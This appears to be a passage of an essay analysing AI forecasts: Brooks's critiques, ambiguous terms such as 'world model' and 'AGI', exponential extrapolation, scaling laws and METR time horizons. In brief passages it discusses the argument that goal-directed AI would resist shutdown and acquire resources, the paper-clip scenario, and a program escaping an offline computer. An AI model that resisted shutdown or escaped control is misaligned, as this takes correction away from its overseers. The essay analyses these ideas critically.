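In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks complained that the people talking about world models don't have to solve real problems with them, and that each understands the term in a different and convenient way. He expected more confusion and a lot of reinvention.

The term has several meanings. In the Othello experiments, it meant network activity that tracks the state of the board. Some companies use it for a network that generates video of what would happen after a given action by a player or a robot. A roboticist may mean a map, or a handwritten geometric description of the kind Brooks's early robots didn't use. Brooks also wants machines to know what has stayed the same since yesterday and what is likely to change today, which is close to the everyday idea of understanding one's surroundings.

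A claim that is true in one of these senses may be false in another. A network may track an Othello board perfectly but be no use for finding a cup in a kitchen, so a robot's failure to find the cup does not show that its network can't track a board game. When Brooks wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT "has no model of the world", he did not distinguish between these senses, so he could still defend the claim in one sense if evidence counted against it in another.

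Brooks singled out plans to learn world models by having AI agents play video games. A game already contains a hand-written model of its geometry and physics, so he thought it "just wacky" to spend tens of millions of dollars extracting that model when developers could read the source code or license it. This is a good objection if a company wants the physics of that game, but a company may instead want a method that will later work on film of streets and kitchens, which have no source code. Games are useful for developing such a method because researchers can compare what the network has learned with the code. Brooks's complaint about the term "world model" is stronger, because a company that says only that it is building one has not said which of these it is trying to do.

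### "Artificial intelligence" itself

The linguist Emily Bender makes the same complaint about the name of the whole field, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it in a proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender says it was a marketing term even then, because McCarthy and his co-authors, including Minsky, needed one label for problems as different as programming languages and artificial neurons. It now covers systems that predict the shapes of proteins, choose chess moves, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender argues that the shared name leads people to think a single technology does all of these things, which creates the illusion of something that learns flexibly.

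Bender is right that the name supports bad inferences. Someone who hears that "AI" can predict the shape of a protein has learned almost nothing about whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice. But her description fits language models less well, because she treats the systems under the label as separate and purpose-built, and one language model can now translate a letter, write a program and answer questions about a photograph. She also objects that the idea of human intelligence rests on race science and on the notion that one number can represent a person's abilities. That history does not settle whether one number can predict a language model's benchmark scores, and the studies of many models found that it largely can.

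Her treatment of "generalization" is more useful for reading AI companies' announcements. In one sense, a system generalizes if it works on data its developers held back from training. In another, the same kind of algorithm can be trained separately for many tasks. In a third, a system learns as flexibly as people do. A developer who has demonstrated only the first can truthfully announce that a system generalizes, and readers may assume the third sense.

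### Definitions by level, by score, by task and by goal

Researchers have tried to replace these words with things they can measure. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems by how well they perform, and separately by whether they are narrow or general. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th, and "virtuoso" the 99th. "Superhuman" means better than everyone. They rated AlphaGo as narrow and virtuoso, and ChatGPT as general and emerging.

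With these grades, no one would have treated AlphaGo's victory as a large step towards general ability. The grades make it much clearer how well a system performs, but a general system has to reach its grade on most of a wide range of tasks, and Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks for later. Suppose a model performs at the 90th percentile on 60% of a list of office tasks and below the median on the rest. Whether it is an expert general system depends on what "most" means and who wrote the list.

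*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities and awards up to 10 points in each of ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage.

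The ten separate scores remove a lot of ambiguity, and GPT-5's zero for memory storage was a specific reason to doubt that it could learn a job over several months. The total is less informative, because a system with full marks in nine domains and none for memory storage would score 90%, though the researchers acknowledge that it would have a kind of amnesia. The choice of domains also relies on how abilities go together in people. A machine might pass the tests in a domain and still lack an ability that every person who passed would have, like the models that could define a rhyme scheme but not use it. A score of 100% would therefore show that a system met this definition of AGI, but not that it could do a particular job.

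Forecasters can avoid the word "intelligence" by naming tasks, but this helps less when the task is very broad. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The 69-year difference suggests that the researchers pictured different things, although neither question mentioned intelligence.

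Forecasts about narrower tasks work better, provided that the forecaster also states the conditions, such as how much human help the machine may have and how often it may fail. Even then, the meaning of a key word can change. "Self-driving", for example, used to describe a family car that needed no driver.

Arguments about the risks of AI often define intelligence as success in achieving goals. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave this idea a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The intelligence of an agent π is

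Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that gives out a limited total reward. *V*(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect to collect there, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

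This formula doesn't refer to consciousness or understanding, so a critic can't refute a risk argument based on it by saying that machines don't really think. A chess program can beat someone without any idea of what chess is. But the value of *K* depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this choice affects the scores so strongly that the measure is subjective. Part of the ambiguity of "intelligence" therefore remains in the choice of language.

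The word "goal" can also change meaning mid-argument. Engineers can say a chess program has the goal of winning because it selects moves that lead to wins. It doesn't follow that the program would try to stop someone from switching it off. People who worry about AI risk reply that almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to keep running and acquire resources. That reasoning is sound for a system that plans around a long-term goal of its own. But success at goals that users set for an afternoon isn't enough to show that a system plans this way, so researchers have to test for such planning separately.

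### When sceptics equivocate

Brooks's reply to the paper-clip story also depends on a suitcase word. He says that a program that clever would understand the problems it was causing. This is plausible if "understand" means being able to predict the problems, but a program could predict them and still cause them, just as a con man can predict his victims' behavior very well and still rob them. Brooks's conclusion that the program would not cause the problems requires "understand" to include caring about the people affected.

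Brooks also listed 22 verbs that people apply to machines, and wrote that machines are totally unlike humans in the capabilities these verbs describe. "Imagine" and "intend" are good examples, because they can describe a process in a person's mind. "Beat" is a poor example, because it describes a result, and a program beats a chess champion in the same sense that a human opponent would. A sceptic who qualifies every verb may overlook what the machine has done.

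The most common version concerns "real" understanding. A sceptic says that a language model doesn't really understand contracts, meaning that it has never owned anything or made a promise, and then predicts that it will miss mistakes in them. The prediction depends on a different sense of "understand", the ability to find mistakes, and the model's lack of experience outside text doesn't show that it lacks this ability.

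Sceptics don't have to supply a full definition of a word like "understanding". Mitchell points out that scientists have long worked with "gene" and "force" while still finding out what those words refer to, and Minsky warned that a strict definition can make things worse when people's ideas are not yet right. But sceptics should say what result would change their minds. Someone who doubts that a model understands contracts could predict that, in unpublished contracts, it will fail to notice that a clause contradicts one forty pages earlier. If the model then finds such contradictions as reliably as a lawyer does, the sceptic should stop predicting that it will miss them, but can still reserve the word "understanding" for people.

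## Extrapolating exponential growth

A forecaster can avoid words like "understanding" by predicting a number, such as a test score. The simplest method is to plot the number's past values and continue the line. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period. Exponentialism, the fifth error Brooks lists, is continuing a line of exponential growth without asking what keeps the growth going.

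Brooks pointed out that a forecast based on exponential growth can fail because the growth reaches a physical limit, because customers stop wanting more, or because the growth was never exponential.

Moore's law ran into a physical limit. A chip only has to detect whether an electric charge is present, so engineers could keep halving the number of electrons until so few were left that quantum effects began to matter. A social network's growth is limited instead by the number of people who can sign up.

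Brooks thought AI progress had never been exponential. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had suddenly improved many AI systems after thirty years of development, and according to Brooks nobody had predicted it. He called it "an isolated event". Others might follow, but no law determined how often. That was a fair objection in 2017 to anyone who expected similar jumps on a regular schedule, because one jump can't establish a rate of growth.

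### The iPod in 2004 and in 2017

Brooks's main example was the iPod: the storage on a model costing about $400 doubled every year from 2003 to 2007. The table continues the doubling and compares it with the iPhone with the most storage, which cost more than $400.

| Year | Doubling every year | What Apple sold |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| 2004 | 20 GB | 20 GB |
| 2005 | 40 GB | 40 GB |
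| 2006 | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| 2007 | 160 GB | 160 GB |
| 2017 | 163,840 GB | 256 GB |
| 2024 | 20,971,520 GB | 1,000 GB |

By 2017 the extrapolation of iPod memory was 640 times too high. Brooks admitted in his essay that he had made such extrapolations himself. When he ran MIT's laboratory, he showed sponsors the iPod figures, continued the curve a few years and asked what people would do with all that memory.

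Brooks had also extrapolated an exponential in print, from only two data points. In *The Other Exponentials*, a 2004 column for MIT Technology Review, he wrote that if the doubling continued, people would carry 20 million gigabytes in their pockets 20 years later. He expected an iPod to hold perhaps 20 million books within ten years, and a teenager in 2024 to be able to carry every film ever made.

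In 2017 Brooks attributed the end of the growth to demand, writing that it collapsed once an iPod could hold any reasonable person's music library. He had already considered this limit in 2004, when he noticed that an iPod could hold the average listener's whole collection. He concluded then that collections would grow, and his forecast was wrong.

Demand is probably not the whole explanation either. A desktop hard disk costing about $400 in 2017 held roughly 10,000 GB, far less than 160,000 GB, though many of its buyers could have used more. Improvement in the technology must therefore have slowed too.

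The 2004 column also contains an extrapolation that was too cautious. Reading one base pair of DNA, a "letter" of the genetic code, had cost $10 in 1990, and Brooks expected it to cost one cent in 2005, a thousandfold fall in 15 years. Another thousandfold fall by 2020 would bring the cost of sequencing a person's 3.2 billion base pairs to $32,000. The actual cost in 2020 was below $1,000, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, because companies had introduced much cheaper methods. Assuming slower progress than the column did in every forecast, on the grounds that exponentials end, would have improved the iPod forecast but made the DNA forecast worse.

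### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

A quantity that grows exponentially follows

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ e^(*rt*),

where *x*₀ is the starting value and *r* the growth rate. It doubles every (ln 2)/*r* units of time. Growth that slows as it approaches a ceiling often follows a logistic curve, also called an S-curve:

*x*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))).

Here *L* is the ceiling and *m* is the time when the quantity reaches half of it. Long before *m*, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so the curve is almost exactly the exponential *L*e^(*r*(*t* − *m*)).

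Suppose a forecaster fits that exponential to the early data and the quantity then reaches a fraction *p* of its ceiling. Dividing the exponential by the logistic gives 1/(1 − *p*), so the forecast is too high by

1/(1 − *p*) − 1 = *p*/(1 − *p*).

The exponential forecast's error is about 1% when the quantity is at a hundredth of its ceiling, 11% at a tenth, 100% at half and 900% at nine tenths. The forecast looks very accurate for most of the doublings, then fails within a few.

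The early data provide almost no information about where the ceiling is. The table shows three curves that start at 1 with nearly the same growth rate.

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

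After six doublings, the two logistic curves differ by only 6%, although one ceiling is a thousand times as high as the other. Ordinary measurement error could easily hide a difference that small.

Sometimes the ceiling on growth is obvious, as with a test score that can't exceed 100%. In January 2025, Long Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many academic subjects. The best model in their paper scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. If we ignore the difference in conditions, the score doubled about every seven months. Another doubling would bring it to 148% in the middle of 2027. A logistic curve through the same two scores reaches 99% in September 2028, or a lower score if some of the official answers are wrong.

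That ceiling is a limit of the exam, and models may keep improving at things the exam doesn't measure. Taking a flat line near 100% as a sign that AI had stopped improving would be the opposite mistake to exponentialism.

### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

Three years after Brooks wrote that no law governed AI progress, researchers at OpenAI published something close to one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions of the next token. When they increased model size and training text together in the best proportion, they found that

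loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05),

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training. This is a power law. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so it lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the computation, about a million times as much.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, did better than one with four times as many that had taken a similar amount of computation to train. They estimated the loss as

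loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. For Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.94. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text would need a hundred times the computation, and its loss would be 1.81.

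Some people use scaling laws to argue for exponential progress despite these steeply diminishing returns. One reason is that developers have increased the computation they use several-fold each year. Another is that a small reduction in errors can make a model much more useful. Suppose a model has a probability ε of making a fatal error at each step, and the errors are independent. Its chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to 50% when *n* is about 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task that the model can complete half the time. If the error rate falls as a power law in computation, and computation grows exponentially, then this length grows exponentially too.

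This is only a rough picture, because real errors are not independent and agents can correct some of them. But it suggests that growth could end when developers can't get enough computation. If computation quadruples every year for ten years, they will need about a million times their starting amount. Investors may refuse to pay for that, or developers may run out of electricity or chips. These are Brooks's economic and physical limits. Even then, better training methods could keep progress going for a while by getting more out of the same computation.

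Brooks's claim that AI progress follows no law is out of date for language models, because researchers have predicted the loss of a large model from the losses of small ones. They have found it much harder to predict which tasks a model with a given loss can do.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known attempt to plot AI progress on a single curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They paid skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, recorded how long each task took, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete in half of its attempts.

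METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Each agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread, gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures imply that β is about 0.8, and that GPT-5 would complete about 23% of ten-hour tasks.

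The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

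The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured many of the models. The last row of the table comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
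| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

By then the models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling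 every 3.6 months.

METR considered fitting a logistic curve instead of an exponential. It decided against this because it had seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in early data would produce very different ceilings. Both reasons are sound, but the first is weaker than it looks. A model halfway to a ceiling would fall short of the exponential by a factor of two. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the estimate, so a single measurement this imprecise could not reveal the shortfall. A run of new models that all fell below the exponential would be much better evidence of slowing.

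### Problems with the measurements

The time a task takes people may not be a consistent measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

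GPT-4 was near the bottom of that easy stretch in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it by early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those two years may be an artefact. But growth didn't slow afterwards. The horizon rose about twelvefold in the next year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, and that rise was well outside the easy stretch.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more generally that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so that each unit means the same amount of improvement. Without such a scale, we can't say that AI is improving exponentially or that it has hit a wall. The same models show exponential progress when the scale is task length in hours, and linear progress when it is the logarithm of those hours. This makes "AI is improving exponentially" a poor claim to argue about. The objection doesn't apply to a claim such as "by next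 December an agent will complete half of these 40-hour tasks", because anyone can check it without deciding how much better 40 hours is than 20.

The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take 8 hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Also counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if the people METR hired for the hardest tasks were also the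 most skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* offers some independent support. It found a doubling time of about five months on a different set of machine-learning tasks, although a language model had estimated how long the tasks would take humans.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in work less like METR's own tasks, such as driving and operating a computer, but the horizons differed greatly. METR expects the horizons for all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Its own tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions, scores that a program can calculate, and no need to know about earlier conversations or an employer's code.

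Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between such tasks and real work by comparing METR's trend with records of how agents performed for staff at OpenAI and Google. The trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026, while the records implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The gap is real, but measuring it at 80% success exaggerates it. Suppose 15% of the tasks that staff give an agent are impossible for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password. The agent then has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may do that only when the tasks are very short. The gap is smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably a few hours at most, compared with about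 a week on METR's tasks.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's other figures suggest otherwise, because the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, which nearly tripled the odds of success. If success falls with length as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the horizon must have doubled a little less than every four months, close to METR's rate. This is a rough calculation from two numbers, and staff may have delegated different tasks in October, but it suggests that the slope of METR's curve is a better guide to office work than its level.

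METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily reward a model for correct code or a valid proof, but not for choosing a good research question, whose value may take years to emerge. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said the results did not surprise him.

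### How the extrapolations turned out

Anyone who wanted to extend METR's curve at the start of 2026 had three doubling times to choose from. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, they give these forecasts for a year after its release:

| Data used | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

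Faisal reports a result of about a working week, which is close to the middle forecast. The match is partly luck, because nobody could have known in January that 2023 was the right starting year, and METR had changed its tasks by November. The highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest, even though all three assume exponential growth. Over a single year, the choice of data mattered more than any limit on growth.

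Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a forecast of this kind on 14 January. She expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote that this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. She also doubted that the measure would still make sense at that length, because several people can usually split a month-long project and work on the parts at the same time. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then be able to work on projects of any size, and the horizon would stop being informative.

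*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made a more aggressive forecast that did badly at first. It predicted that the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially as AI took over more of the work of improving AI. In August 2025 a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that its curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. No model released that year came close to four hours.

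Yet by November 2026 the project thought that events were running ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) based this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

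That is a lot to conclude from one estimate with such a wide range. Outsiders can't check it either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This mildly supports extending the curve, but a logistic curve doesn't show strong diminishing returns until it is fairly close to its ceiling.

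If AI is speeding up AI research, doubling times will get shorter, and people who extend the current exponential will underestimate progress. The first error on Brooks's list also covers forecasts that are too low, and he thought people were probably underestimating AI's long-run effects. But the three ways he gives for an exponential to fail would all make forecasts too high.

### Brooks on steam power

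Brooks has also been surprised by growth that continued. In his January 2026 scorecard, he wrote that he had not foreseen how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. Total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or 38% a year by his calculation, which he called a very high rate for any complex technology.

Brooks also makes a long extrapolation in the same scorecard. Quantum computers could factor a 4-bit number in 2001 and a 35-bit number by late 2024. Each extra bit doubles the size of the number, so that was 31 doublings in 23 years. Brooks wrote that at this rate it could take another 500 years to factor the 1,024-bit numbers in the weakest form of RSA encryption, though the arithmetic gives more than 700. He was making fun of quantum computing, and he acknowledged that better error correction could change things. But a slow trend may be no more reliable than a fast one, as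 the cost of DNA sequencing showed.

Brooks returned to the subject on 8 November 2026 in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026), which compares AI with steam power. Steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines in 1712. More than fifty years later, a more efficient design let factory owners build away from rivers. By about 1838 steamships could carry enough coal to cross an ocean and still make a profit on their cargo, and from 1884 steam turbines generated electricity. Then petrol cars replaced steam cars, and steam was no use for aeroplanes or rockets. Steam still generates much of the world's electricity, but after about 1900 it was no longer the best solution to new problems.

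Brooks expects the same to happen eventually to neural networks and reinforcement learning, which he says have had "tremendous success after success". He says we do not know when they will run out or how far they can go. He argues that people should be working on successors now because new technologies take decades to become practical.

This position is more modest than his 2017 claim that people were grossly underestimating how long AI would take, and it is easier to defend. But it doesn't help with predicting dates. People kept finding major new uses for steam for almost two centuries, so a sceptic in 1780 who predicted that the new uses would run out would have been right, but would have missed railways, steamships and power stations.

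Growth can also continue after one method reaches its limit. Transport kept getting faster after steam because engineers switched to other engines. Each type of engine followed its own S-curve, and a new type took over as the last levelled off. Brooks's advice to work on successors assumes that AI could progress in the same way. His argument therefore supports investing in alternatives to neural networks, but it gives little reason to expect AI as a whole to slow down.

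### Patel and Erdil on timing

The same month, two people who had followed the same evidence reached very different conclusions about AI timelines. On 13 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

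Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Full automation is harder than matching the best experts, so the ten-year gap between 2030 and 2040 overstates the disagreement. They differ more clearly about the next few years.

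Patel's argument depends on whether success in mathematics predicts success in AI research. Some of that research resembles mathematics because a program can check the result. For example, an agent can try a thousand ways to make training faster and measure each one. Other parts depend on deciding what is worth trying, and METR's results on those parts favour Erdil. But those results cover only the models of one autumn, and models were also poor at research mathematics not long before they began to solve famous problems. If METR's staff start to find AI-designed tests useful within the next year or so, Erdil's 20% will look too low.

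## Imagining technology without limits

The second error on Brooks's list, which he calls imagining magic, is to talk about a machine that nobody has built as if it had no limits. Many of the most alarming claims about AI concern such machines, so unlike an extrapolated curve, they can't yet be compared with data. In 2025 Brooks made a similar criticism of people's hopes for generative AI.

The name comes from Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer who in 1945 proposed using satellites in fixed positions above the Earth for worldwide radio. Between 1962 and 1973 Clarke wrote three laws, which Brooks (2017) quotes in full:

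1. If a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something possible, he is almost certainly right. If he calls it impossible, he is very probably wrong.
2. People can find the limits of the possible only by going a little way past them.
3. Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic.

### Newton and the phone

To illustrate the third law, Brooks imagined bringing Isaac Newton from the late 17th century to the present-day chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone. Newton watches a film of the English countryside, listens to church music he knows and reads his own annotated copy of the *Principia* on the screen. He sees the phone light up the dark, take photographs, do arithmetic and count his steps. Newton had explained gravity and split white light with a prism, but he never separated chemistry from alchemy. Brooks thought Newton could not have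 given even a rough account of how the phone worked.

Brooks then suggested that Newton might not realise the phone needs charging, since a prism works for ever. Newton might also think that if the phone can make light without fire, it can turn lead into gold.

Brooks applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI). His argument runs:

1. People do not know the limits of a technology far beyond their own.
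2. If they do not know its limits, they cannot rule out anything that someone says it will do.
3. So nobody can falsify claims about it.
4. Claims that nobody can falsify rest on faith, not science.

Brooks was answering people who, when he doubted that AGI was dangerous, told him he did not understand how powerful it would be. One target was the writer Sam Harris. In the comments under the essay, Brooks says he argued with Harris before Harris gave a TED talk on losing control of AI. Brooks noted six errors in the talk, and two of them, magic and Hollywood plots, partly inspired his list.

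In that talk, Harris imagined a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so Harris concluded that the machine would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The multiplication is right, but the speed of thought also depends on how many steps the thinking takes. By METR's measurements, today's agents are usually only several times faster than people. Even a machine that thought a million times faster would have to wait for the results of a drug trial. Brooks had good reason to object to claims like this one, but it is falsifiable because Harris gave a specific number.

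### Unknown limits and unknown powers

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. Newton could have left the phone on overnight to test the idea that it would run for ever. A claim is falsifiable if some observation would count against it, even if nobody can make that observation yet. Most claims about future machines are therefore only untested. They become unfalsifiable when the person making them answers every objection by giving the machine more power. If a sceptic asks how a program would escape from a computer with no network connection, Brooks is right to reject the answer that it would simply be clever enough to find a way.

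Newton would probably also have underestimated the phone. In the blog version of the essay, Brooks asks whether Newton would guess that he could use it to talk to people anywhere in the world, which he could, given a signal. In the magazine version a month later, Brooks moved worldwide calls to the list of things Newton sees demonstrated, leaving only the questions about charging and gold, where Newton's likely mistake is to expect too much. The blog version is the better thought experiment because it includes a real ability that would have sounded as absurd as making gold.

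Not knowing a machine's limits is therefore no reason to think it will be safe or a long way off. Brooks does not always accept this. He writes that the properties of AGI are "completely unknown", but he also says that a machine clever enough to subvert society for the sake of paper clips could never exist, which he could not know if the first claim were true.

### Clarke's first law and Brooks

Brooks admitted that he should probably be wary of the part of Clarke's first law about impossibility. Boing Boing seems to have thought the law applied to him too, since its headline about his article called him a "distinguished scientist". Brooks was 62, and Clarke had joked that "elderly" in physics meant over thirty.

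Brooks has always said that AGI is possible in principle. When a reader recalled being told as a boy that the universe did not contain enough electrons to build a thinking machine, Brooks answered that he would like to think he was a thinking machine himself. By Clarke's law, he is therefore almost certainly right about AGI and very probably wrong about the paper-clip machine. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) used the law, half-jokingly, to support the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was 58 and had written that superintelligent AI was possible.

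The law is witty but poor evidence, because people remember the scientists who said that aeroplanes were impossible and forget the ones who correctly said the same of perpetual motion machines. It also does not apply to most of Brooks's claims, which are about timing. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's list of things we were "not on the verge of", including the end of coding as a job and AI programs replacing scientists. Nearly two years later, people still do both jobs, although AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

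### Yudkowsky on warning signs

The best reply to Brooks on timing is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, although it does not mention Brooks. Yudkowsky argued that people will not get a clear signal that AGI is close. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable AI under control. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay ten days after Brooks's magazine article.

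The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% did something about the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because everyone who hears it knows they can leave without looking foolish, even though smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. He expected every sign of approaching AGI to be like the smoke, in that people could always argue about what it meant.

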